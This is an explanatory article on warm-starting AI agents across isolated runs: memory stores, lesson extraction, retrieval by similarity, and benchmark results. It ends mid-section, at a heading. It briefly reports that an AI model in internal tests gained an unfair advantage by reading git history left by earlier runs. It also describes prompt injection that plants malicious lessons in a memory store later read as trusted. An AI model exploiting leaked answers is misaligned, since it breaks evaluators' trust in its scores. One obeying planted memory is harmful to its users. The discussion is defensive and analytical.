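# Carrying an AI agent's knowledge from one isolated run to the next: gains and contamination risks

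## Fresh containers and what a new run can inherit

A warm start is a run that an AI agent begins with knowledge saved from earlier runs. Most runs start cold, without that knowledge, because developers test agents, and often deploy them, in environments that are deleted afterwards along with whatever the agent learned. Researchers began building ways around this in 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both included memory that persists between runs in their tools for building agents. A new run can then skip work that an earlier one has done, but it can also inherit test answers, mistakes and an attacker's instructions.

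An agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and executes the actions the model chooses. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together in a cycle. The harness assembles a context, which is everything the model receives in a single call. The model reasons over the context and picks an action, such as running a command. The harness executes the action and adds the result to the context for the next call, and the cycle repeats until the agent returns an answer. The model has no access to anything outside the context, so a lesson saved on disk can't affect its reasoning until the harness inserts it or the agent opens the file.

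A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from a clean starting state to a final result. Its trajectory is the full record of observations, actions, tool results and outcome. A verifier is the procedure that decides whether the run succeeded, and for a coding agent it is usually a test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, where the verifier should check whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent says in its final message. (Anthropic calls a run a "trial", a trajectory a "transcript" and a verifier a "grader".) The resulting score reflects both the model and the harness.

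The run takes place in a container, a packaged filesystem and set of processes separate from the host computer. Developers can reset the container to the same state every time.

### Why each run starts clean

Scores are comparable only if the runs began under the same conditions, and even small differences can matter. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks such as building software from source. The top systems on leaderboards for such benchmarks are often only a few points apart. If computing resources can change a score that much, a container that still holds a previous run's files is hardly a neutral starting point.

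Clean starts also keep runs independent of one another. A model's output varies from run to run, so testers repeat each task and measure the success rate. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. This calculation is valid only if no run affects the next. What earlier runs leave behind can raise or lower the success rate. If an earlier run has exhausted the machine's memory, several later runs may fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude in effect got an unplanned warm start, gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by previous runs.

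Isolation can also limit the damage an agent does. An agent with a command line can delete files, install software and contact other machines. *Sandbox Agents* describes OpenAI's isolated environment as having its own filesystem and shell, with controlled access to external systems. A destructive command run there should affect only that container, which the developer already planned to discard.

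### What isolation costs

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, manuscript dated 2027) describes a toy software maintenance case in which an agent has to make a code repository work with a new release of a library. The agent runs the tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release no longer contains. It replaces the function everywhere with the apparent successor. A targeted test passes, but the full suite exposes a regression, so the agent reverts the change and adds a small compatibility wrapper instead. All the tests then pass.

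Now suppose twenty more tasks involve the same repository, and each starts from the same container image, in which the build is still broken. Nothing learned in one run reaches the next, so every run has to get the build working before it can start its own task. If the diagnosis, the false start and the wrapper take fifteen steps, the twenty runs spend three hundred steps on one fact about one library, and some may never get past the false start.

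OpenAI's argument for memory is largely that it reduces this repetition. According to OpenAI's *Agent memory*, a run that follows a long, laborious one should need less exploration, which saves time and tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for), and users should not have to repeat corrections. These are design aims, and whether agents achieve them has to be measured.

### The loop and its notation

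Knowledge from one run can reach the next through a memory store kept outside the container, where it survives the reset. After each run, a program, often a language model with a suitable prompt, extracts lessons from the run's trajectory and adds them to the store. A lesson is any piece of knowledge drawn from an earlier run and kept for later ones, such as a sentence of advice or a working script. When the next run begins, the harness puts some of the lessons into its context, or the agent looks them up. The process then repeats with the new run's trajectory.

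A little notation makes the loop easier to discuss. Let M_k be the contents of the store before run k, and let C_k be the part of the store that reaches the agent in that run. A retrieval rule R chooses that part by looking at the task and the store:

C_k = R(task, M_k)

After the run, an update rule U takes the old store and the new trajectory T_k and produces the store for the next run:

M_{k+1} = U(M_k, T_k)

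In a cold start, M_k is empty, so C_k is also empty. The update can add, rewrite or delete lessons, or change nothing.

In the library example, M_1 is empty, so the agent has to do the whole diagnosis in the first run. U then writes M_2, a note that identifies the missing function and records that a wrapper restores the build but a blanket replacement breaks other tests. The second task concerns the same repository, so R returns the note, and the agent can write the wrapper at once.

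The model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, stay fixed throughout. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026), a benchmark of long sequences of related professional assignments, gives a more general rule in which experience may change the weights, the state that the harness keeps, or both. For a frozen model, this rule reduces to the one above because only the stored state can change. Run 20 therefore uses the same model as run 1. If the tasks, the harness and the starting container are also the same, any difference in performance beyond chance must come from C_k.

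Commercial products follow the loop fairly closely. In the service that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents, each session starts with a fresh context and loses its state at the end, but a developer can attach a memory store. The store appears as an ordinary directory inside the container, and the agent reads and writes it with the same tools it uses for other files. In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", a process that runs between sessions, reviews past sessions and reorganises the stored memories. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that developers can let the process change the store automatically or review the changes first. U can thus operate during a run, or afterwards on many trajectories at once.

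The notation simplifies by assuming that runs happen one at a time and that the store stays fixed during each run. In Anthropic's service, several sessions can share one store and their writes stay in sync, so a lesson from one run may reach another that is already in progress.

### Snapshots, compaction and retraining

A developer could also save the container itself. OpenAI's toolkit for agents has one setting for resuming an interrupted workflow together with the state of its container, and another for starting a new session from a snapshot of saved files. A snapshot taken after the library fix would save the next run from repeating it. But a snapshot preserves all the saved files, including abandoned edits and any solution the earlier run left behind, and it is useful only where those same files are needed. A lesson keeps only selected information, usually restated, and can go into a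 container that shares no files with the original. Luo and colleagues continue their example with a second repository in which a different function has failed. The old patch is useless there, but the debugging strategy carries over: reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, run the targeted tests before the full suite, and roll back when something else breaks.

The two are not always clearly separate. In OpenAI's design, the lesson files sit in the agent's workspace, so they reach a later run only if someone preserves that part of the workspace or copies the files across.

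A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long run the harness may condense the earlier part of the record to make room, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* distinguishes compaction, which helps the current run continue, from memory, which helps later runs start.

Retraining can build experience into the model's weights so that nothing needs to be delivered at the start of a run. But it requires access to the weights and a good deal of computation, and training on new material can overwrite older abilities, a problem researchers described in neural networks as early as 1989. Removing a bad lesson from the weights also requires training the model again. A lesson in a store is easier to inspect and withdraw. Anthropic's service, for example, records a new version each time a memory changes, and a developer can restore an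 old one. But stored text takes up room in the context and has no effect in any run where R doesn't select it.

### Contamination of a test and contamination of a store

The word "contamination" has two meanings in this field. Applied to a test, it means answer leakage, where a run gets information about the answers by some means other than the ability being tested. The git history was one source of leakage in Anthropic's evaluations, and a memory store can easily become another. If the first run solves a benchmark task and leaves a lesson containing the working patch, a second run on the same task can pass by copying it. The lesson itself is sound, and would help a developer who had to fix the same repository repeatedly, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the agent is capable.

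A store is contaminated when it holds content likely to mislead later runs. Some lessons are wrong from the start. The agent in the library example might have stopped after its one passing test and recorded that the successor function is a safe replacement everywhere. Other lessons become outdated. The note about the wrapper was true when the agent wrote it, but it becomes false when a later release of the library brings the old function back. Hildenbrand and colleagues warn that an agent's own past becomes a source of error unless stored information stays accurate.

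A planted lesson is one that an attacker caused to be stored, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. *Claude Managed Agents*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's service, warns that an injection could write malicious content into a store, which later sessions would read as trusted memory. The notes are not an authoritative source and report no actual attack, but Anthropic's own documentation confirms that an agent can write to an attached store by default, unless the developer chooses read-only access.

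The two kinds of contamination can occur separately, and they call for different checks. A store of true lessons can invalidate a benchmark, while a store full of errors may lower the score without affecting the benchmark's validity. Provenance, the record of which run, source and evidence a lesson came from, is relevant to both. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that identifies the agent and session behind each memory. Such a log can show that a lesson came from a run on a test task, but it cannot show that the lesson is true.

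### Early systems, 2023 to 2024

By 2020, language models could already learn a task from examples in their context. In 2023, several groups began adding material from the agent's own earlier attempts. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short reflection after each failed attempt, then retried the same task in a reset environment with the reflection in its context. It usually kept only one to three reflections. On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the agent had solved 130 after twelve trials, while an agent that retried without reflections stopped improving around the sixth or seventh. The 130 is a cumulative count over repeated attempts at the same tasks, so it gives little evidence of how well a lesson would work on a new task.

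*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a warm start in the sense used here. Its agent played the video game Minecraft and saved each working program to a library once a second instance of the language model GPT-4 had judged the task complete. The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, created a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent succeeded in all twelve attempts with the library and in eleven without it. The library mostly reduced the effort needed. Crafting a diamond pickaxe, for example, took an average of 19 rounds of prompting with it and 36 without. The same library also helped AutoGPT, another agent program, which went from no successes to four in twelve attempts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that what one agent has stored can help another.

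In *ExpeL* (2023, published at AAAI 2024), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated gathering experience from using it, partly because the strongest models were available only through their owners' interfaces and outsiders could not retrain them. Their agent first practised on a set of training tasks, with retries in the manner of Reflexion. A language model then compared failed with successful trajectories and kept a running list of general insights, dropping those it voted down in light of later evidence. In evaluation, the agent had one try at each unseen task, with the insights and the most similar past successes in its context.

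## Turning a finished run into reusable lessons

The update rule U has to turn a long record into something short enough for a later agent to use. Luo and colleagues sort the trajectory of the library fix into incidental residue (such as metadata), details specific to that repository, and patterns that could work elsewhere. Extraction has to discard the residue and separate the patterns from the details, and the model doing this can easily keep the wrong part.

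### From trajectory to stored lesson

Most systems follow roughly the same five steps, although some merge or skip a few of them.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao et al., 2024) draws lessons only from runs that appear to have succeeded. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) also uses failed runs, since these can show a later agent what to avoid.

Both systems have a language model read the task and the trajectory and label the run a success or a failure, because an agent at work often lacks the verifier that a benchmark provides. In ReasoningBank, the judge is the same model as the agent and is instructed to consider more than the final answer. For example, if a user wants a shop's most-searched items and the agent never sorted the list by number of searches, the judge should treat the run as a likely failure.

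The ReasoningBank prompt has the model explain why a successful approach worked, or find the cause of a failure and propose a way to prevent it. With one trajectory, this explanation is a guess, because nobody has checked that a different action would have changed the result. Ouyang and colleagues also ran each task five times and had the model compare the attempts. On 187 shopping tasks, the agent's best answer out of five was right 55.1% of the time with lessons from these comparisons and 52.4% with lessons drawn from each attempt separately, a difference of about five tasks.

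**A lesson should state when it applies.** In ReasoningBank, each trajectory yields at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The prompt favours general advice over advice tied to one website or query. This helps a lesson transfer, but it can remove details about where the lesson holds, and the format has no separate field for them. The store keeps the original task and trajectory with each lesson, so someone could check the lesson against them.

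**A new lesson should be merged with what the store already holds.** ReasoningBank only appends new lessons, so duplicates and contradictions stay in the store. Ouyang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the lessons' content. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that condenses near-duplicates once a category holds 20 lessons and caps the category at 30. It also counts how often each lesson preceded a success or a failure, so it can evict lessons that keep preceding failures.

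### An invented example

The following trace is invented. An agent has to total a shop's sales for one month.

1. Task: write the total value of the March 2026 orders in `orders.csv` to `answer.txt`.
2. Open the file. It covers January to April, with dates such as 03/02/2026.
3. Load it with the date reader's default setting, which takes the first number as the month whenever it can.
4. Filter for March: 288 orders.
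5. Open the shop's monthly summary: 388 orders in March.
6. Search the raw dates for a first number above 12. There are many, including 27/03/2026.
7. Reload the file with the day first.
8. Filter for March again: 388 orders.
9. Add up the values and write the total, 17,615 euros.
10. Verifier: passed.

A good lesson from this run might read: "If an order export from this shop has slashes in its dates and any date starts with a number above 12, load the file with the day first. Then check the number of orders against the monthly summary before calculating anything. This lesson is based on one run, which the verifier passed. The count went from 288 to 388 when only the date setting changed."

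The cause is unusually clear here because the agent changed one setting between lines 4 and 8, and the count then matched an independent source. A later agent can also use the lesson to recognise the situation and to notice if the advice has failed. The lesson leaves out the total, which would be useless for April and would reveal the answer if the same task came up again in a test.

An overgeneralised lesson from the same trace would be "Always load dates in CSV files with the day first." It fits all ten lines, and an agent following it would pass the same task again. But in an export from an American supplier, 04/03/2026 means 3 April, and the agent would count the order in March without any error message. The verifier's pass in line 10 supports the total for only one file, so it can't show which other files the rule applies to.

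### Five forms of lesson

The same experience can go into the store in several forms. The date lesson could be saved as the whole ten-line trace, the short rule above, a sequence of steps with placeholders for the file and month, a skill file that also explains the shop's other exports, or a program that takes a file and a month and returns the total.

| Form | What it preserves | What it loses | Main cost |
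|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | Every recorded action and result, including dead ends | Little, but the useful part may be hard to find | Space in the context of each later run |
| Short written rule | The main point, and its conditions if the writer includes them | The order of the steps and most of the evidence | A model call to write it |
| Multi-step workflow | The order of the steps | Names and values, and often the reasons to depart from the sequence | Writing, and more context than a rule |
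| Skill file | Conditions, steps and background, sometimes with scripts | Whatever the writer left out | Writing and upkeep; the agent also has to use it |
| Executable program | Exact actions that a computer can repeat | The chance to adapt halfway through | Testing, and repair when the environment changes |

Agent Workflow Memory, published in September 2024, is an example of the workflow form. Each workflow describes a goal and lists steps, each recording the page state, the agent's reasoning and the action. The prompt directs the model to extract routines smaller than a whole task. Given a request to buy dry cat food and have it delivered, the model might keep "search for a product" and replace "dry cat food" with a placeholder. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. For example, after learning to find a place by name on a map, the agent added steps to get the place's postcode.

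Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites. The agent learned as it worked through the tasks in sequence, and completed 35.5% of them, against 23.5% for the best published agent without human-written, site-specific knowledge. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so a workflow from one task might almost solve the next. To check for this, the researchers also tested the agent on only one task from each template. It still completed 33.2% of these, against 20.5% for a baseline without workflows.

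The language model's rewriting may account for less of this gain than the method's description suggests. In another test, a simple program removed duplicate action sequences and invalid steps, and stored the rest without any abstraction. The agent scored 35.6% on WebArena, practically the same as with the model's rewriting. On Mind2Web, which tests individual actions across a wider range of websites, the agent got 45.1% of steps correct with the rewritten workflows and 43.4% with the program's. Whether the workflows expressed actions as code or as ordinary text made hardly any difference.

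Workflows can also mislead agents. On Mind2Web, agents with workflows chose the correct page element more often than a baseline without them, but scored slightly lower on choosing what to do with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes followed the workflow when the page required a different action.

Programs make this problem worse because the agent doesn't reconsider the steps while a program runs. Wang and colleagues turned workflows into functions that the agent could call. The share of correct steps rose by 1.3 points, but the share of whole tasks completed did not, and agents called the functions in only 18.5% of tasks. In flight booking, for example, the website may list nearby airports after the user types "New York", and a fixed program has to choose one without having seen the list. In the date example, a program would work well as long as the shop kept the same columns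 and date format.

Skill files leave more room for judgement. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 20 tasks with 100 variations in total, from filling in court forms to analysing earthquake data. An agent completed 10.2% without a skill and 74.5% with human-written skills. The researchers chose tasks that the agent usually failed without help, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary work. Averaged over six models, skills written by language models raised the score to between 27% and 31%, depending on the method. About a third of the human-written skills included scripts, while almost all the generated ones contained only instructions.

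More examples did not always produce a better skill. In one category, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote skills after seeing one, three or five variations of a task. Accuracy was 56.7% with one, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. Zhong and colleagues think the model dropped useful details to make the skill fit every example. This was a small test, but it suggests that too many examples can cause overgeneralisation, as well as too few.

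### ReasoningBank and the use of failures

Ouyang and colleagues published ReasoningBank in September 2025 and compared it with two other forms of memory on 684 WebArena tasks. Synapse, a 2024 method, gives the agent past trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory gives it workflows. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Model | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
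| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Short written lessons did best with all three models. Workflows, which had helped GPT-4 much more a year earlier, now changed scores by between -0.9 and +3.6 points compared with no memory. Newer models may already be able to carry out many of the routines that workflows record. But the setup also differed from the 2024 experiment. Ouyang and colleagues used the same way of choosing memories for every method, whereas the original system collected workflows separately for each website and put them in the agent's memory together. Ouyang and colleagues were also testing their own method against rivals.

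ReasoningBank also improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With it, the share of issues resolved rose from 34.2% to 38.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

ReasoningBank's short lessons added little to token use. A task used about 50,800 tokens without memory and 53,100 with ReasoningBank, including the tokens for judging the run and writing the lessons. It used 58,500 with Synapse and 59,400 with Agent Workflow Memory. The lessons took up some of the context, but the agent also needed fewer steps.

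Ouyang and colleagues reran the shopping tasks with lessons from successes only, to find out what failures contributed. ReasoningBank scored 46.5% this way and 49.7% with failures added, a difference of about six tasks out of 187. Adding failures raised Synapse's score by 1.1 points and lowered Agent Workflow Memory's by 2.2. A plausible reason is that a warning can describe a mistake, while a workflow drawn from a failed run gives the agent steps for repeating it.

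### Combining lessons from several runs

A lesson from a single run rests on very little evidence. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams of agents that works in two stages for this reason.

The first stage runs after every task. A model receives the task description, the actions and the outcome, and must return one to three lessons. The prompt requires concrete actions: which tool functions the agent should have called, which patterns worked or failed, and which steps to take next time. It rules out vague advice such as "communicate better".

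The second stage, consolidation, happens after every N tasks. The system groups runs whose lessons are similar in meaning. If a group contains at least two successful runs, the model receives the task, lessons and outcome of each successful run and writes a general strategy with a title and a detailed description. The system then removes any strategy whose source runs are all also sources of another strategy. When an agent later uses a strategy, the system updates that strategy's counts of successes and failures and shows the next agent the resulting success rate beside the advice.

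Requiring two successes excludes some accidental ones, but the consolidation prompt contains no failures. If two runs had succeeded by loading dates with the day first and a third had failed on an American file because it did the same, the prompt would include only the two successes. The failure could later lower the strategy's success rate, but it couldn't help the model write the missing condition about date format. Rewriting old lessons into new ones can also carry an early error forward.

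One stored strategy from the coding tasks recommends that the first agent create a working file before the team starts planning. It came from seven runs and had 24 recorded successes and 22 failures. This 52% success rate is useful to the next agent, but it doesn't show whether the strategy helped, because the team might have succeeded as often without it.

The timing of consolidation mattered when Wu and colleagues tested four intervals on coding tasks with the model Qwen3-32B. Their score combines the quality of the work with the quality of the team's communication, averaged over the sequence of tasks. Consolidating every five tasks gave 49.4, while intervals of 2, 10 and 20 gave 45.1, 46.9 and 47.3. The same team without any memory scored 48.0, so memory helped only at the five-task interval. They argue that early consolidation relies on too little evidence and late consolidation delays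 the use of helpful experience. Gaps of a few points could partly be chance, though.

### Who decides whether the run succeeded

All of these procedures depend on a correct verdict about whether the run succeeded. If the agent in the date example had stopped at line 4 and declared success, the same careful extraction would have produced the lesson that the default date setting works for this shop, and a more detailed prompt would only have made that wrong lesson more convincing.

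If a judge marks a failed run as successful, a system that learns from successes stores a faulty method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this happened with some of their workflows. If the judge marks a successful run as failed, that system only loses a lesson, but a system that also learns from failures may store a warning against a method that works.

A verifier is the best way to tell whether a run succeeded, if one exists and checks the right thing. Otherwise, the easiest substitute is the agent's own model, which makes many mistakes. ReasoningBank's judge agreed with the true result on 72.7% of shopping tasks, compared with 50% for random guessing. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest with perfect labels. This is encouraging,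 but random errors are probably easier to tolerate than real ones. A model that misreads day-first dates will do so repeatedly, as both agent and judge, and the store will fill with wrong lessons that agree with one another.

SkillLearnBench provides some evidence on what happens when an agent repeatedly revises its own skills. In one method, the agent wrote a skill, tried it, reviewed its own trajectory and revised the skill. In another, after each failed attempt, it could question a teacher who had the human-written skill and gave hints without revealing it. Zhong and colleagues ran both methods for four rounds on office tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, while the agent's actions drifted further from those of a successful run. With the teacher, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round. The researchers conclude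 that external feedback produces real improvement because it adds new information, whereas repeated self-revision mostly rearranges what the skill already contains.

This result comes from one model and three kinds of task. In the main experiment, which allowed one self-revision or up to two rounds with the teacher, self-feedback did better on average (31.1% against 27.5%). On the same office tasks, averaged over six models, its lead was larger (53.5% against 30.9%). One reason may be that the teacher's hints produced longer sets of skills that the agent often ignored. So a single self-review can be worthwhile, and the evidence against self-feedback applies to repeated rounds. The teacher also supplied much more than a verdict, so the experiment can't show how well a simple pass or fail from outside would have worked.

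Asgari and colleagues used Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which uses one prompt to draw lessons from an agent's trajectories and another to edit them into a "playbook" that the agent reads. Before the main test, the agent attempted ten practice tasks in each of five settings, such as airline customer service. ACE added lessons to the playbook based on these attempts and a pass or fail grade for each. The grades came from the benchmarks' own labels and stood in for feedback from an expert helping to set up the agent. After that, ACE received no more grades and had to infer from the trajectories whether the agent had succeeded.

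With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average score over five repeats of 50 tasks rose from 81.2% with an empty initial playbook to 84.0% with the graded one. The gain of 2.8 points had a standard deviation of 5.9 points across the repeats and a 95% confidence interval of −4.6 to +10.2, so the result is compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a loss. On the customer-service half of the tasks, where following company policy leaves no obvious sign of success, the score rose by 6.4 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2. On the other half, where the agent writes code and can see whether it runs, the score fell by 0.8 points. This pattern fits the idea that grades are most valuable where the environment gives the least feedback, but five repeats are too few to establish it.

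The comparison also gave the graded playbook ten extra attempts in each setting as well as the grades, so even a clear gain would not have shown that the expert's judgement caused it. A separate test with the researchers' own version of ACE used the same starting playbook throughout. When the agent kept editing the playbook based on its own verdicts, it scored 3.2 points lower on customer service than when the playbook was frozen. The loss disappeared when an evaluator calibrated on the ten graded tasks judged the runs instead. The drop is in the same direction as the drift in SkillLearnBench, but it is well within the noise, since scores on the 25 customer-service tasks varied by 4 to 13 points between repeats.

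## Delivering lessons to a new container

A harness can deliver lessons to a new run in several ways. Suppose the store holds the lesson about the shop's day-first dates. The harness could paste it into the prompt or attach a directory containing it as a file. It could also compare the new task with everything in the store and deliver only the closest lessons, or give the agent a search tool. If the lesson is a program, the harness could run it. Many products combine several of these methods.

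| Route | What it requires | When the lesson takes effect | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | A harness that can edit the prompt | From the first model call | It uses up context even when the task doesn't need it |
| Mounted directory of files or skills | Storage that outlives the container, and file tools for the agent | When the agent opens the file | The agent never opens it |
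| Retrieval before the run | A searchable store and a description of the task | From the first model call | An unsuitable lesson ranks first |
| Search during the run | A search tool or command line | When the agent searches | The agent doesn't search, or uses the wrong words |
| Replay of a stored program | An environment that still matches the program | As soon as the program starts | The program breaks, or finishes without doing the task |

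Anthropic's service keeps the store's files outside the container and mounts them as a directory at `/mnt/memory/` followed by the store's name. The harness adds a note about the directory to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, so the agent knows where to look. The developer's own application can read and write the same files, so a person can add known facts before the first run. Anyone else who can write to the directory, including an attacker, can also affect later runs.

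Skills can arrive as files too. OpenAI lets developers load them from a local directory or a git repository. For a large local collection, the agent can see an index first and load only the skills it needs.

### Memory files in OpenAI's toolkit

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, combines prompt text, files and search. By default, it keeps its memory in the container's workspace, in a layout that looks like this (with some files left out):

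```
workspace/
  sessions/              records of past conversations
  memories/
    memory_summary.md    the harness puts this in the prompt
    MEMORY.md            the agent searches this
    rollout_summaries/   the agent opens these for detail
```

At the start of a run, the SDK inserts `memory_summary.md` into the developer prompt, which holds the application's instructions to the model. The summary contains generally useful tips, the user's preferences and an outline of what else is in memory. If earlier work looks relevant, the agent searches `MEMORY.md` for keywords from its task and opens the summaries of individual runs only when it needs more detail. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent has to recognise that a search is worthwhile and choose the right keywords. An agent searching for "April orders" could easily miss a note filed under "date formats".

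An agent needs a command line to read memory, and it also needs file-editing tools to correct memory during a run. OpenAI instructs agents to treat memories as guidance and to trust the current environment where the two disagree. By default, an agent that finds an outdated note can fix it during the run. Developers can turn off reading and writing separately. If they turn off only reading, the agent starts without lessons from earlier runs but still records lessons for later ones.

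The SDK writes new lessons in two phases when the container's session closes. First, a model summarises each conversation and takes compact notes. The SDK gives it the conversation without the system messages, the developer messages or the agent's reasoning, and cuts the middle if the conversation is too long. In the library example, the false start with the successor function came in the middle, so in a much longer run the notes might leave out the warning about it. In the second phase, another agent looks for patterns across the notes and updates `MEMORY.md` and the summary. If there are too many notes, the SDK keeps those from the most recent conversations.

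Because these files are in the workspace, a new container starts with an empty memory, even if the developer has turned the memory feature on and the agent has already finished many runs elsewhere. To give the next run a warm start, the developer has to preserve the whole directory by keeping the old container running, resuming it from its saved state, starting the new one from a snapshot, or putting the directory on mounted storage such as Amazon S3.

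Snapshots skip mounted remote storage, so a developer who keeps `memories/` on S3 has to mount it again in the new container. A program that copies the directory before the session closes will miss the latest lessons. In its worked example, OpenAI runs the closing step explicitly before reading the files.

Agents that use the same memory directories in the same workspace can share lessons, which may be undesirable. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of an engineering agent and a finance agent with separate directories, so that neither one's analysis ends up in the other's memory. In the worked example, a compliance investigation, working habits such as checking the list of documents first are kept in memory, while conclusions about the case go into a memo for a human reviewer.

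### Does standing text help?

Text that enters every prompt has to help often enough to be worth including. The best evidence on this comes from AGENTS.md, a file that developers add to a code repository to instruct coding agents. It usually describes how the code is organised and how to build and test it, and more than 60,000 public repositories have one. Developers write these files by hand or have an agent generate them by inspecting the repository, so they are not strictly lessons, but they reach the agent in the same way as a standing summary of lessons.

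In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared agent runs with no context file, with a generated one and, where available, with the developers' own. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose popular repositories had no developer-written context files, and built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less well-known repositories that did. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. A task counted as solved if all the tests passed.

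Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new benchmark, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21), but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark. Gloaguen and colleagues give 19% as the maximum increase for developers' files, but in their cost table this is the average across the four combinations. With GPT-5.2, the cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

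The agents acted on what the files said. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But descriptions of the repository's structure did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the context file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although its text was already in the prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the repository doesn't already document.

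*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite effect on resource use. Codex recreated 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and median output tokens fell by about 17%. Median total tokens, which include everything the model read, rose by about 1%, although the mean fell by about 10%.

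The two results do not necessarily conflict. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines and chose files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They did not test whether the code was correct, apart from checking 50 tasks for empty or trivial changes. A run can be faster because the agent did less needless exploration or because it did less testing, and their measurements can't distinguish between the two. A short file may well save time on small jobs, but neither study shows that it reliably improves success.

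### Choosing lessons by similarity

If standing text costs something in every run, it makes sense to deliver only the lessons that fit the task. A common way to do this is to convert the task and each lesson into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let q be the embedding of the task and v_i the embedding of lesson i. Their cosine similarity is

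s_i = (q · v_i) / (‖q‖ ‖v_i‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The retrieval rule R from the first section can then be written as

C_k = fit_B(top_n{lesson i in M_k : s_i ≥ τ})

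The rule first drops every lesson whose similarity is below a threshold τ. It then ranks the rest by similarity and keeps the top n. (Most papers call this number k, but here k numbers the runs.) Finally, fit_B adds lessons to the context in order of rank and stops before their total length exceeds a budget of B tokens.

Suppose the agent from the shop example has to total the April orders in an American supplier's export, and each embedding has only three numbers, which measure how strongly the text concerns dates in order files, monthly totals and the American supplier. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and people usually can't interpret them individually. The task's embedding is q = (2, 2, 1), which has length 3.

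| Stored lesson | Embedding | Similarity to the task | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load order exports with the day first, then total the month | (3, 4, 0) | 14/15 = 0.93 | 60 tokens |
| The American supplier's exports put the month first | (2, 1, 2) | 8/9 = 0.89 | 80 tokens |
| The American supplier accepts returns for 30 days | (0, 0, 1) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 40 tokens |

A threshold of 0.7 removes the lesson about returns. With n = 1, the agent receives only the day-first lesson, reads 04/03/2026 as 4 March and leaves an April order out of the total. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove the correct lesson and keep the wrong one. With n = 2 and a budget of 150 tokens, both lessons fit and the agent can see that this supplier is an exception. With a budget of only 100 tokens, the second lesson does not fit.

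Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same things, and the day-first lesson is about order files and monthly totals. But similarity doesn't measure whether the lesson's advice holds for this file. The harness could filter lessons by supplier before ranking them. Stating where the lesson applies would also help. The careful version in the previous section applied only to the shop's own exports, so the agent could have seen that it didn't cover this file.

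### One match or three

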